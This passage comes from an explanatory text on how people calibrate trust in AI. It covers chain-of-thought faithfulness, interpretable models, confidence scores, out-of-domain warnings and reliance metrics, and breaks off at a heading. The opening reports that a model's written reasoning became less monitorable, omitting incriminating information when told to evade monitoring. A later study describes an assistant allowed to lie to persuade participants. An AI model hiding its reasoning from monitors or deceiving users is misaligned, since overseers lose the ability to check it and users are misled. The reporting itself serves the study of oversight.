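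*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) criticizes the hint test. It argues that written reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and that searching for certain words can mislead because a model may mention a hint that did not affect its reasoning. Any short account leaves things out, and an incomplete account is not necessarily false. But the doctor needs to know whether the model used the hint, because that determines whether the answer counts as independent evidence.

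Written reasoning that is not fully faithful can still be useful to a safety team if it reveals enough for the team to detect certain kinds of behaviour. Researchers call this property monitorability, and it can get worse as models improve. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, states that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra can control its written reasoning better and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. The model card calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

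OpenAI adds that the findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring. It also reports that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall, and says it saw no sign of reasoning hidden inside unrelated text. Even so, it concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their chains of thought.

Astra also uses looped Transformers, which run information through the same layers repeatedly, so that more of the work can happen without appearing as text. The experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further, until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all. The same doubts apply to an AI agent's reports on its own work, which an operator may have to approve.

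### Rudin's case for interpretable models

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (Rudin, 2019) argues against relying on post-hoc explanations. If an explanation matched the model in every case, it could replace the model. An explanation that people do need must therefore be wrong in some cases. If it is wrong in one case in ten, the operator doesn't know which one, and so has reason to doubt all ten. An interpretable model avoids this problem because its own computation is the explanation.

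Rudin disputes the usual objection that simple models are less accurate, arguing that for tables of meaningful data, such as age or blood pressure, the difference is often small or absent. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. A model of three short rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted new arrests about as well as COMPAS. She also uses COMPAS to show how an approximation can mislead. Journalists built a simple model of its scores and concluded that the program depended on race, but Rudin argues that this does not follow, because race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data. Afroogh and colleagues warn of the same error in general terms.

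Defenders of post-hoc methods can answer that an imperfect explanation may still help someone find a fault. In *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016), Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin deliberately trained a bad model to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 students who had studied machine learning. Ten of the students trusted the model before they saw which parts of the pictures it had used, and three did afterwards. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cause rose from 12 to 25.

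The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because an engineer who suspects that the model is relying on the snow can cover the snow and run the model again, whereas a nurse may act on a false explanation before anyone can test it. Afroogh and colleagues likewise accept that explanation tools help developers find errors, but they want experts to check a system's outputs and don't want users to be given post-hoc explanations instead.

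Rudin's argument is strongest for systems like the ward's risk score, which works from a table of measurements. It is less useful to an operator who uses a chatbot, since nobody can build a chatbot simple enough to follow step by step. Even when an interpretable model is available, it guarantees only that the explanation is faithful. The nurse still couldn't use the page of 40 weights, and the people who could see the apartment-price formula overlooked its fault.

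### When the advice and the explanation disagree

According to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023), a poor explanation may lead a user to reject correct advice, and a persuasive one may lead a user to accept wrong advice. Morrison and colleagues measured both effects in their bird study. They used a test to divide their 136 participants into 83 experts and 53 non-experts. Each participant identified 12 birds from photos, saw the AI's identification with an explanation, and could then change their answer.

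The explanation was either a sentence about the bird's appearance or the three most similar photos. Each person saw three birds for each combination of right or wrong advice and correct or incorrect explanation. An explanation counted as correct if it fitted the species the AI had named, even if that was the wrong species, so a correct explanation was not necessarily faithful. For example, three photos of the wrongly named species counted as a correct explanation of a wrong answer.

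Non-experts who had started with a wrong answer switched to the AI's correct one 26 percentage points less often when the photos didn't fit than when they did. For experts the gap was 16 points, but the evidence for it was weak (p = 0.10).

When the AI was wrong, experts who had identified the bird correctly by themselves kept their answer in only 29 per cent of cases if the photos fit the AI's answer, compared with 57 per cent if they did not. The study gives little evidence about whether non-experts give up correct answers in the same way, because only about 7 per cent of their first answers were right. The written explanations made much less difference to how often people switched answers, and confident wording such as "definitely" had no measurable effect.

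Morrison and colleagues suspect that people take the model to be more certain when its three photos show the same species than when they show different ones. In this study, agreement among the photos did not indicate whether the advice was right, because the researchers had paired fitting and non-fitting explanations equally often with right and wrong advice. In a real system, photos of different species might be a useful warning that the model is at risk of a mistake. A deployer could check this on cases where the right answer is known, by counting how often the photos agree when the model is right and when it is wrong.

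## Confidence scores and out-of-domain warnings

A birdwatcher can tell from three photos of different species that an identification is uncertain, but only by noticing the disagreement and interpreting it correctly. Some systems indicate uncertainty directly. A confidence score is the system's estimate of the probability that its output is correct. An out-of-domain warning tells the operator that the current case is unlike the cases the maker used to test the system. Both help the operator decide how far to rely on an output, but neither explains why the system produced it.

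### Calibration and separation

A confidence score is calibrated if outputs with a stated confidence of 90 per cent are correct 90 per cent of the time, and the same holds for every other value. If a system gives 100 outputs at 90 per cent confidence and 70 of them are correct, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

To combine such gaps into one figure, engineers sort the outputs into bins by stated confidence and calculate the expected calibration error (ECE):

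ECE = Σ (|*Bₘ*| / *N*) × |conf(*Bₘ*) − acc(*Bₘ*)|

Here |*Bₘ*| is the number of outputs in bin *m*, *N* is the total number of outputs, conf is the average stated confidence in the bin, and acc is the share of the bin's outputs that are correct. If the same system also gives 200 outputs at 60 per cent confidence, and 110 of them (55 per cent) are correct, the ECE is (100/300) × 20 + (200/300) × 5 = 10 points.

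An expected calibration error (ECE) of zero, like a low overall failure rate, can hide a serious fault. If 90 of 100 outputs at 90 per cent confidence are correct, confidence matches accuracy in that bin, but the ten wrong outputs might all concern patients on beta-blockers.

A calibrated score also has to separate right outputs from wrong ones. The two hypothetical systems below are both perfectly calibrated, and each is right 70 times in 100. The operator has time to check 50 outputs and starts with the least certain.

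| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 70% for all 100 outputs | 90% for 50 outputs, 50% for the other 50 |
| Correct outputs | 70 | 45 of the first 50, 25 of the others |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong outputs among the 50 checked | 15 on average | 25 |

The operator can learn from System A's score how good the system is overall, but not which outputs to check. The AUC, used earlier for the sepsis model, measures how well confidence scores separate correct outputs from wrong ones. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen correct output has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. If ties count as half, it is 0.5 for System A and about 0.74 for System B.

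Poor calibration is often the easier fault to repair. If outputs marked 90 per cent are right 70 per cent of the time, the maker can relabel them as 70 per cent. Relabelling can't help System A, because all of its outputs have the same score.

### From a better signal to a better decision

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tested whether people use such scores well. They asked 72 people recruited online to predict whether individuals in US census data from 1994 earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw eight facts about each individual, such as age, occupation and marital status. They practised on 20 cases with feedback and then judged 40 more. For each case, they made their own prediction, received information about the model's prediction, and chose which of the two to submit. They gained five cents for each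 correct answer and lost two cents for each wrong one.

Half of the participants saw a well-calibrated confidence score, phrased as the number of times out of ten that the model is right about similar people. They chose the model's prediction more often when its confidence was above 80 per cent, while participants without scores chose it about equally often at every level of confidence. However, the scores did not make the final answers significantly more accurate.

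The researchers suggest that the model and the participants found the same cases hard. When the model's confidence was high, most participants already agreed with it, so showing them the score could change few answers. When its confidence was low, participants gained nothing by relying on their own judgement, because they were less accurate than the model even in those cases. Overall, participants were right 65 per cent of the time and the model 75 per cent. A low score helps only if the operator has a better source of information, such as another test, a colleague or a fact that the system lacks.

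Half of the participants did have such a fact, because the researchers gave them a model that ignored marital status and told them so. These participants relied on the model as much as the others did, which was reasonable because the omission lowered its accuracy by only about one percentage point. In the Hanover scenario, by contrast, the missing fact decided the case.

In a second experiment, nine new participants saw a bar chart of Shapley values instead of a confidence score. Like the people who saw neither, they chose the model's prediction about equally often whether its confidence was high or low. The difference from the group with confidence scores was statistically significant, but nine people are too few to show that such charts never help.

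### When the confidence label misleads

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, examined what happens when an AI's stated confidence is wrong. The 184 participants attempted 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. After each answer, they saw an AI suggestion labelled with high, medium or low confidence and could change their answer. The researchers simulated the AI so that they could make it right on exactly ten puzzles. People in a pilot study had solved about 26 per cent of the puzzles without help.

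On eight puzzles, the label showed high confidence in a right suggestion or low confidence in a wrong one. On seven, it showed high confidence in a wrong suggestion or low confidence in a right one, and on the other five it was "medium". The second and third rows of the table give the odds of a harmful response relative to a helpful one, so 1 means both were equally common.

| | Label fitted | Label misled |
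|---|---|---|
| Gain in accuracy after the advice | 20 points | 2 points |
| Giving up a right answer for wrong advice, relative to keeping it | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Rejecting correct advice, relative to accepting it | 0.54 | 6.29 |

The largest effect was on correct advice labelled low-confidence, which participants mostly rejected. A system that understates its confidence can therefore lead users to reject much of its correct advice.

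Fregosi and colleagues call the first column calibrated confidence and the second miscalibrated, but calibration is a property of many outputs together. A perfectly calibrated system is still wrong on one in ten of the outputs it marks 90 per cent, and those errors would fall in the second column. The study therefore measures how strongly people follow the label in individual cases, not how a calibrated system compares with a miscalibrated one. The labels were also nearly useless as a guide, since they were right on eight of the 15 puzzles marked high or low.

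Participants rated the suggestions as slightly more useful when the confidence label fitted (2.21 against 2.09 on a four-point scale). The researchers think people may have sensed when it did not. The level of confidence shown affected the ratings more. They averaged 2.48 with high confidence and 1.87 with low. A deployer who asks staff which version of a system is more useful may therefore choose the one that sounds more certain.

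Everyone solved the same puzzles in the same order, so differences in difficulty may account for some of the results. The participants were members of the public, and specialists may be harder to sway on questions in their own field.

### Certainty in a language model's prose

Chatbot users usually see no confidence score and have to infer the model's confidence from its wording. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared these inferences with the models' internal confidence. They used GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a version of GPT-4o, all of which are now old. For multiple-choice questions, internal confidence was the probability that the model assigned to its chosen letter. For trivia questions, the researchers showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and measured the probability that the model assigned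 to "true".

In the first set of experiments, 122 people read answers with the models' ordinary explanations and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. On the multiple-choice questions, they generally overestimated the models' accuracy. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' internal probabilities. The internal probabilities therefore contained useful information about the models' errors that was missing from the explanations.

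The overestimation may be smaller in ordinary use. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 were right only 55 and 50 per cent of the time. Someone who expected the models' usual accuracy would have guessed too high. The choice of questions does not explain why people were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Another 179 people read explanations that differed in length and in how sure they sounded. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The shortest version gave only the answer and how sure the model was. Greater length alone raised people's confidence in the answers but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones (AUC 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the shortest).

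Steyvers and colleagues next estimated what would happen if a model's wording matched its internal probability, so that it wrote "I am not sure" only when that probability was low. They kept only the responses in which the wording happened to match. With these responses, people's confidence was closer to the models' real accuracy, and people told right answers from wrong ones better than readers of the ordinary explanations had.

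However, the participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. Few of them had specialist knowledge, and when they overruled the model they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model was right on 39 per cent of the same questions. As in the census experiment, people who recognised a doubtful answer had no better answer to replace it with, although a doctor or an engineer with access to other evidence might have one.

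### Monitoring the operating domain

A confidence score is least dependable in unfamiliar cases, because the maker can check calibration only on cases like those it has collected. EASA's guidance therefore calls for a separate check on whether each case lies within the operating domain . Several of its objectives for machine learning concern the two signals:

| Objective | What the maker should provide | Example for a diversion aid |
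|---|---|---|
| EXP-04 | An indication of confidence in the output, based on measurements or quantified uncertainty | "Fuel on landing: 95% likely to be between 2,200 and 2,600 kg" |
| EXP-05 | A check that the inputs are within the operating domain | A warning that the crosswind is stronger than any in the training data |
| EXP-06 | A check that the outputs are within set performance limits | A block on a flight time that would require an impossible speed |
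| EXP-07 | A check that confidence is within set limits | A warning when confidence in the ranking is below a fixed minimum |
| EXP-18 | Training and instructions on what to do with the results of these checks | "If the warning appears, choose the airport without the aid" |
| EXP-19 | Information about unsafe operating conditions in time for the operator to act | A warning before the crew commits to an airport |

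EXP-05 covers both the range of the inputs and their distribution. A range check compares each value with a minimum and a maximum, so it would accept a ward patient with a pulse of 55 and a breathing rate of 30, because many patients have one or the other. A check on the distribution could detect that the two rarely occur together, and might have flagged some of the patients on beta-blockers, whose pulse stays slow as they deteriorate.

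Both checks use only what the system measures. In the Hanover scenario, the weather, runways and fuel were unremarkable, and traffic was not an input, so a monitor on a learned version of the aid could have reported that everything was within the domain while the airport filled up. The maker also has to define the domain. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025), a preprint, points out that developers get no further guidance on how to do this.

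EXP-18 matters because an operator who receives a warning but has no procedure for it has to improvise. A crew told that a case is outside the domain must know whether to ignore the aid, ask for a second opinion or use only some of its figures, and must have practised that response.

### Why most warnings can be false

Suppose 1 per cent of inputs lie outside the domain. A detector catches 95 per cent of these, but also raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of the inputs inside the domain. Out of 10,000 inputs, it would correctly flag 95 of the 100 outside the domain and wrongly flag 495 of the 9,900 inside it.

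| | Outside the domain | Inside the domain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 95 | 495 | 590 |
| No warning | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 |

Only 95 of the 590 warnings, about 16 per cent, are true. As with the alarm for a rare aircraft fault, ordinary cases are so common that false alarms outnumber true ones. To make half of the warnings true without missing more cases, the maker would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5 per cent to just under 1 per cent.

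The operator cares more about whether the output is wrong than whether the input is outside the domain, and a system can be right outside its domain by luck or because the difference doesn't matter. Suppose the system is wrong on 30 per cent of the inputs outside the domain and 5 per cent of those inside, and the detector's mistakes are unrelated to the system's. Then only about 53 of the 590 warnings, or 9 per cent, accompany a wrong output.

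*Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) found that about nine in ten participants responded to alarms roughly as often as the alarms were true. If nurses did the same here and could not tell true warnings from false ones, they would act on about 15 of the 95 true warnings, so the detector would protect about 15 per cent of unfamiliar cases despite catching 95 per cent of them.

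The share of warnings that are true also changes with conditions. If a new disease raised the share of inputs outside the domain from 1 to 20 per cent, 83 per cent of the warnings would be true. Nurses who had learned to dismiss warnings after months of false alarms would then be ignoring mostly true ones. The hospital could still notice the change, as with the sepsis alerts at the start of the pandemic, because the share of cases with a warning would rise from 6 to 23 per cent.

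### Describing the limits in advance

A deployer can also describe a system's limits before people start to use it, which avoids false alarms. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 418 adults in the United Kingdom and a skin cancer detection model. Each participant judged 15 cases and, for each one, saw the image, a melanoma score, a heat map and a reliability score. The reliability score measured how closely the model's processing of the image resembled its processing of similar training images. In one case the melanoma score was 98 out of 100 but the reliability score was 11.

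Five groups received different introductions. One saw no examples, one saw two confident predictions, one saw two unconfident ones, and one saw one of each. The fifth also saw one of each, and learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the prediction.

This disclosure did not make people more wary. The fifth group's trust in individual predictions was about six points higher on a 100-point scale than that of the group without examples. It did not differ significantly from that of the fourth group, which saw the same kinds of examples without the warning about small changes. Compared with no examples, the fifth group's introduction significantly affected how closely trust matched the model's performance for only three of the six performance measures.

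Trust did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases either, which is unsurprising because participants never learned which predictions were correct. Ventura and colleagues also found that the set of cases a person saw explained far more of the variation in calibration than the introduction did, and they infer that people noticed differences in the quality of the predictions. But they measured calibration as the distance between a person's ratings and the model's performance on that set, and this distance would vary between sets even if everyone gave the same ratings.

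An average accuracy figure also does little to guide single decisions. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants learned that an AI had been right about 76 per cent of the time. After seeing its answers, they were right on only 49.8 per cent of the questions. If the AI was about as accurate as before, they must have rejected many of its correct answers. Explanations then raised their confidence but not their accuracy, which was 48.8 per cent. Operators weigh the system's confidence against their own, and either can be misplaced. In the study, the surer participants had been of their own answer, the less likely they were to adopt a conflicting one from the AI.

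### Using the two signals together

For case-by-case decisions, the evidence favors confidence scores over explanations. In the census experiment, confidence scores changed how much people relied on the AI from one case to the next, but the Shapley chart did not. There is less evidence for out-of-domain warnings. Ventura and colleagues showed the reliability score to every participant, so we cannot tell from their study whether it helped.

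This advantage holds only if the score separates right outputs from wrong ones in the deployer's own cases and the operator can do something useful when it is low. A hospital can test the first condition by recording the stated confidence and the outcome for each patient. With 100 outputs marked 90 per cent, chance alone will usually move the share of correct ones by no more than six points either way, so a gap of 20 points would be hard to attribute to chance. With only ten patients on beta-blockers, chance could produce a gap of that size, and the hospital would need many more cases to judge the score for that group.

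The domain monitor can also control when the score appears. If a case is outside the domain, the maker has no evidence that "90 per cent" means nine correct outputs in ten. The display could then replace the number with "confidence unknown", so the nurse does not have to reconcile a high score with a warning beside it.

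## How trust forms and how its calibration is measured

An operator who sees "confidence unknown" beside an output still has an opinion of the system, formed by training, colleagues and earlier outputs. That opinion influences what she does with the next output. In 2004, Lee and See reviewed how people form such opinions of automation and of each other. AI researchers still use the review's terms and argue about them.

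### Performance, process and purpose

According to Lee and See, people base their trust in a system on information about its performance (what it does, including its past record), its process (how it works) and its purpose (what its designers built it for). A nurse may trust a risk score because it was right about her last ten patients, because it uses the same measurements she would, or because its makers designed it to find patients who are getting worse.

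People also infer one kind of information from another, sometimes wrongly. A doctor who saw the Epic sepsis model flag several patients correctly might have assumed it detected early signs of infection, when it had apparently learned partly from what clinicians were already doing. Explanations mostly add information about process, so an explanation could correct this mistake if it is faithful to how the model works, or reinforce it if it isn't.

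New users have not yet seen a system perform, so their trust has to rest on other things, such as what they have read or heard about it. In one experiment that Lee and See describe, operators who had read a description of the automation's purpose began with a high level of trust in that purpose. People respond more slowly to warnings after false alarms, but in another experiment a rumour that understated the false alarm rate counteracted this delay. A hospital's announcement of a new system, or a complaint in the staff room, can therefore shift trust before anyone on the ward has evidence of how the system performs.

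### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Trust calibration is the match between a person's trust and the system's trustworthiness. It differs from the calibration of a confidence score, which is a property of the system. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capability overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust. They also define resolution, which is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability, and specificity, which is how much it reflects a particular function of the system or its capability at a particular time.

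Suppose a risk score is right for 45 per cent of patients on beta-blockers, who make up a tenth of the ward, and for 95 per cent of the others, so that it is right 90 per cent of the time overall. A nurse who expects every score to have a 90 per cent chance of being right is perfectly calibrated on average, but she overtrusts the score by 45 percentage points for patients on beta-blockers. Her trust has no resolution, meaning that it does not vary with the score's accuracy for different patients. A questionnaire about the system as a whole would not reveal this.

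A pilot whose trust has functional specificity might rely on a diversion aid's fuel figure but doubt its ranking. People can make such distinctions. In process control experiments, a fault in one automatic controller did not reduce operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently. Temporal specificity means that trust falls as soon as conditions change, for example when a new disease reaches the ward.

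### How trust changes with experience

Trust and reliance affect each other. An operator who distrusts a system seldom uses it, so she sees little of what it can do and has no reason to trust it more. Lee and See point out that this matters most for automation that acts, such as a pump controller, because operators cannot watch it work once they have switched to manual control. A nurse, by contrast, can still see a risk score that she ignores. Lee and See suggest that not seeing the automation work is one reason trust does not fully recover after it improves.

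Trust also takes time to catch up with a change in the system. Lee and Moray modelled the delay with a first-order differential equation, the simplest form of which is:

d*T*/d*t* = (*C* − *T*) / *τ*

Here *T* is the operator's trust, *C* is the level of trust that the system's current performance would justify, and *τ* is the time constant, which sets how slowly trust changes. If a faulty update cuts the justified level from 90 to 50 and *τ* is 20 alerts, then after 20 alerts trust will have fallen 63 per cent of the way, to about 65, which is still 15 points too high. Lee and See report that the time-series model accounted for 60 to 86 per cent of the variance in operators' reliance. A deployer who knows about the fault can shorten the delay by telling the operators.

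A small fault with unpredictable results can reduce trust more than a large but constant one, because operators can learn to compensate for a constant fault. People also rely on faulty automation if they know about the fault in advance. Warning a nurse that the score is less reliable for patients on beta-blockers might therefore protect her trust in it for her other patients.

One error often lowers trust more than one success raises it. This can look like prejudice against machines, but some of the asymmetry follows from ordinary learning. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, compare people's reports with a standard formula for revising a belief about an AI system's accuracy after *c* successes and *f* failures:

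belief = (*S* × *p* + *c*) / (*S* + *c* + *f*)

The initial belief is *p*, and *S* is its weight, expressed as a number of observed cases. If *p* is 80 per cent and *S* is 10, one success raises the belief to 9/11, or about 82 per cent, while one failure lowers it to 8/11, or about 73 per cent. The failure has more effect because it was less expected. After that failure, the system must be right four times in a row to bring the belief back to 80 per cent.

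The data came from 240 people who each did 30 tasks with an AI system. After each task, they learned whether the system had been right and stated how likely it was to be right in future. In 67.3 per cent of the 7,200 cases, the stated belief did not change. When it did change, it moved roughly as far as the formula predicts. The slope was 0.95, where 1 would match the formula, but only 0.49 with the unchanged reports included. Biswas and colleagues warn that an unchanged report does not prove that someone learned nothing. A person whose belief rises from 80 to 82 per cent may repeat the old number.

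Early experience with a system can have a lasting effect on trust. Lee and See cite evidence that people trust a system less if it starts out unreliable and then improves than if it starts out reliable and then gets worse. *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences* (Malamas and Koutras, 2026) describes a similar pattern among people who sorted simulated security alerts with an AI tool. Participants who received misleading advice early kept checking and overriding the tool even when it was right, while others gradually came to accept almost all of its advice. But all participants saw the same alerts in the same order, so the early errors alone cannot explain why some became sceptical and others did not.

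How operators respond to errors may also affect their trust. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) reports an experiment in which some participants corrected the boxes that a simulated system had drawn around objects in pictures, while others only marked its answers as right or wrong. Those who made corrections trusted the system less and thought it less accurate. Both groups thought it was getting worse, although its accuracy never changed. When participants instead adjusted a list of words that indicated a text's topic, which is partly a matter of opinion, making corrections did not have this effect, and both groups thought the system was improving. A hospital that asks nurses to correct a risk score could therefore lower their trust in it for reasons unrelated to its accuracy.

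### Learning from an adviser's mistakes

All of this assumes that people find out when the system was wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested what happens when they don't. In their third experiment, 420 psychology students answered 30 questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic. They then received advice on five of them from an assistant that argued for whichever answer the researchers assigned it. The assistant was either right on all of the first four of these five questions or wrong on all four. Half of the groups learned the correct answer after each question.

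The fifth question was always one the student had answered correctly with high confidence, averaging 95 per cent. This time the assistant argued for the wrong answer. Some students discussed each question with it in a chat that used GPT-4.5, a model OpenAI has since retired, and others saw only a one-line hint. The table gives the share who abandoned their correct answer.

| | Assistant right on the first four | Assistant wrong on the first four |
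|---|---|---|
| Chat, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Chat, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

Students who got feedback learned to distrust a bad adviser. Without feedback, they found an adviser about as persuasive after four wrong answers in a row as after four right ones, and the difference was not significant. Many operators also work without feedback. For example, a nurse who never hears what happened to a patient after a transfer gets no feedback on that patient's score.

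The 67 per cent in the first row shows a different problem. These students had good reason to trust the assistant, because it had been right every time before. That trust did not help them recognise its one piece of bad advice, and two-thirds of them gave up a correct answer they had been almost sure of.

Jones and colleagues conclude that reliance tends to start high and fall with evidence of mistakes, rather than build up gradually. The results of their first experiment, which gave feedback, fit this for bad advisers. The share of disagreeing students won over by an assistant that was always wrong fell from 56 per cent on the first question to 35 per cent on the fourth. But feedback also seems to have strengthened reliance on the good adviser in the third experiment, where the share won over was 38 per cent without feedback and 67 per cent with it. The researchers had told the model to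 be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to lie, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often an ordinary system's mistakes would convince a nurse.

### Reported trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

A researcher can ask people how much they trust a system, record whether they follow it, or check whether they follow it in the right cases. These measures can give different results. In the second experiment by Jones and colleagues, which gave no feedback, students noticed to some extent that the bad adviser was worse, rating how often it was wrong at 4.0 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.0 for the good one. Yet they adopted its final suggestion about as often, in 89 per cent of cases compared with 90 per cent for the good adviser.

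The review *Trust and Calibration in AI-mediated Decision Support under Conditions of Risk* finds that a fall in reported trust does not consistently lead to a matching fall in reliance. Few of the studies it covers measured behaviour after the system's performance got worse. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026), for example, defines recalibration as the difference in reported trust between people who saw an error and people who did not, which does not show whether anyone would act differently.

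Part of the gap comes from operators' confidence in their own ability. People tend to take manual control when they trust themselves more than the system, so the same level of trust can lead to different behaviour. Lee and See cite a study of a navigation aid in which errors reduced reliance more among drivers in a familiar city than in an unfamiliar one. Workload matters too. People whose only task was to watch an automated system detected almost all of its failures, but people with several other tasks, including experienced pilots, detected fewer.

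How often a person follows a system's outputs does not show whether they used it well. Someone who follows 80 per cent of the outputs may have rejected only the incorrect ones or rejected 20 per cent at random. Measuring appropriate reliance, which means following the system when it is right and not when it is wrong, requires comparing its outputs with the correct answers.

### Three ways to score reliance

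*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that made this comparison and found three ways of scoring it. Ten used the traditional view, which is based only on whether the AI's advice and the person's final answer were right. Ten others used the appropriateness view, which Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023. It also includes the person's answer before seeing the advice, and counts only cases where either that initial answer or the AI's advice was right, but not both. The last two used the dominance view of Cabitza and colleagues, which is about whether the AI's influence helped or harmed the decision.

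The table below lists the terms used for the same events in each of the three views. It leaves out cases where a person abandons an answer that was as right or as wrong as the AI's.

| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
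| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

The labels can mislead anyone who compares studies, because a nurse who corrects her mistake after good advice shows "appropriate reliance" in one study and "beneficial over-reliance" in another. Under the traditional view, the error in the fifth row counts as over-reliance even though the nurse would have made it without the system. Her decision in the sixth row counts as appropriate reliance even though she may have ignored the advice.

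Schemmer and colleagues avoid both problems with two ratios. Among cases where the person's first answer is wrong and the AI's is right, relative AI reliance is the share in which the person switches to the AI's answer. Among cases where the person's first answer is right and the AI's is wrong, relative self-reliance is the share in which the person keeps their own answer. A perfect operator scores 1 on both.

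### An example with 100 cases

Suppose nurses judge 100 patients, first alone and then with a system's advice. The nurses' first answers and the system's advice are both right for 60 patients and both wrong for 10. Only the system is right for 20, and only the nurses are right for the other 10, so the nurses alone get 70 right and the system alone gets 80. Assume the nurses never change an answer that matches the system's advice.

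With the advice alone, the nurses switch in 14 of the 20 cases where they should switch and hold in 6 of the 10 where they should hold. When the hospital adds an explanation to each piece of advice, they switch in 18 of the 20 cases but hold in only 3 of the 10.

| | Advice alone | Advice with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers | 80 of 100 | 81 of 100 |
| Over-reliance, traditional view | 14 of 20 (70%) | 17 of 20 (85%) |
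| Under-reliance, traditional view | 6 of 80 (7.5%) | 2 of 80 (2.5%) |
| Relative AI reliance | 14 of 20 (0.70) | 18 of 20 (0.90) |
| Relative self-reliance | 6 of 10 (0.60) | 3 of 10 (0.30) |
| Helpful switches | 14 | 18 |
| Harmful switches | 4 | 7 |

The explanation made the nurses more willing to follow any advice and worse at telling right advice from wrong, although it slightly improved accuracy. Before, they switched to right advice 70 per cent of the time and to wrong advice 40 per cent of the time, a difference of 30 percentage points. Afterwards, the figures were 90 and 70 per cent, a difference of 20 points.

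Accuracy misses this because it adds the two abilities together. The number of correct answers is:

60 + 20 × (relative AI reliance) + 10 × (relative self-reliance)

Cases in which only the system is right are twice as common as cases in which only the nurse is right, so accuracy gives relative AI reliance twice the weight of relative self-reliance. Nurses who followed all the advice would score 1 on relative AI reliance and 0 on relative self-reliance, but they would still get 80 cases right, as many as the nurses who thought about the advice without seeing an explanation. As the system improves, there are fewer cases in which only the nurse is right, so accuracy becomes a weaker measure of whether nurses can catch the system's mistakes.

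As in the earlier example with 100 diversion recommendations, fewer errors can still mean more harm. Suppose rejecting right advice causes one unit of harm and abandoning a right answer to follow bad advice causes *k* units. The harm from disagreements then goes from 6 + 4*k* to 2 + 7*k*, which is an increase whenever *k* is greater than 4/3. So if following bad advice is more than a third more harmful than rejecting good advice, safety falls even though accuracy rises by one point.

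The ratios also have practical drawbacks. In this example, relative self-reliance is calculated from only ten cases, so a fall from six to three could easily be due to chance (p = 0.37 if the cases are independent). A system that is rarely wrong would take a very long time to produce enough such cases. Researchers can plant errors to speed this up, but then the system is less reliable than the one the nurses will use, and nurses who notice will trust it less.

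Calculating either ratio also requires the person's initial answer, and in 20 of the 22 studies participants gave one before seeing the advice. Many operators see the advice from the start. Committing to an answer first may change how people treat the advice, as it seemed to in the apartment-price experiments, so scores from these studies may not apply to those operators.

### Who the experiments tested

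In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were novices, often crowd workers recruited online. Nearly half of the studies used tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise, and seven simulated the AI. This limits what can be inferred from the research about professionals such as hospital nurses, especially about their relative self-reliance. Novices, like the non-experts in the bird study, are often wrong on their own, so they have few correct answers to keep when the AI is wrong.

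Most of the studies also measured reliance in single, separate decisions. Raees and Papangelis found little research on how reliance develops as people keep using a system or as the system's performance changes. A one-hour experiment cannot show whether a nurse still checks low scores after six months without an error. More studies measured over-reliance than under-reliance (13 versus 8). Most used tasks with one correct answer, unlike many uses of a chatbot.

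### The case against calibrating trust

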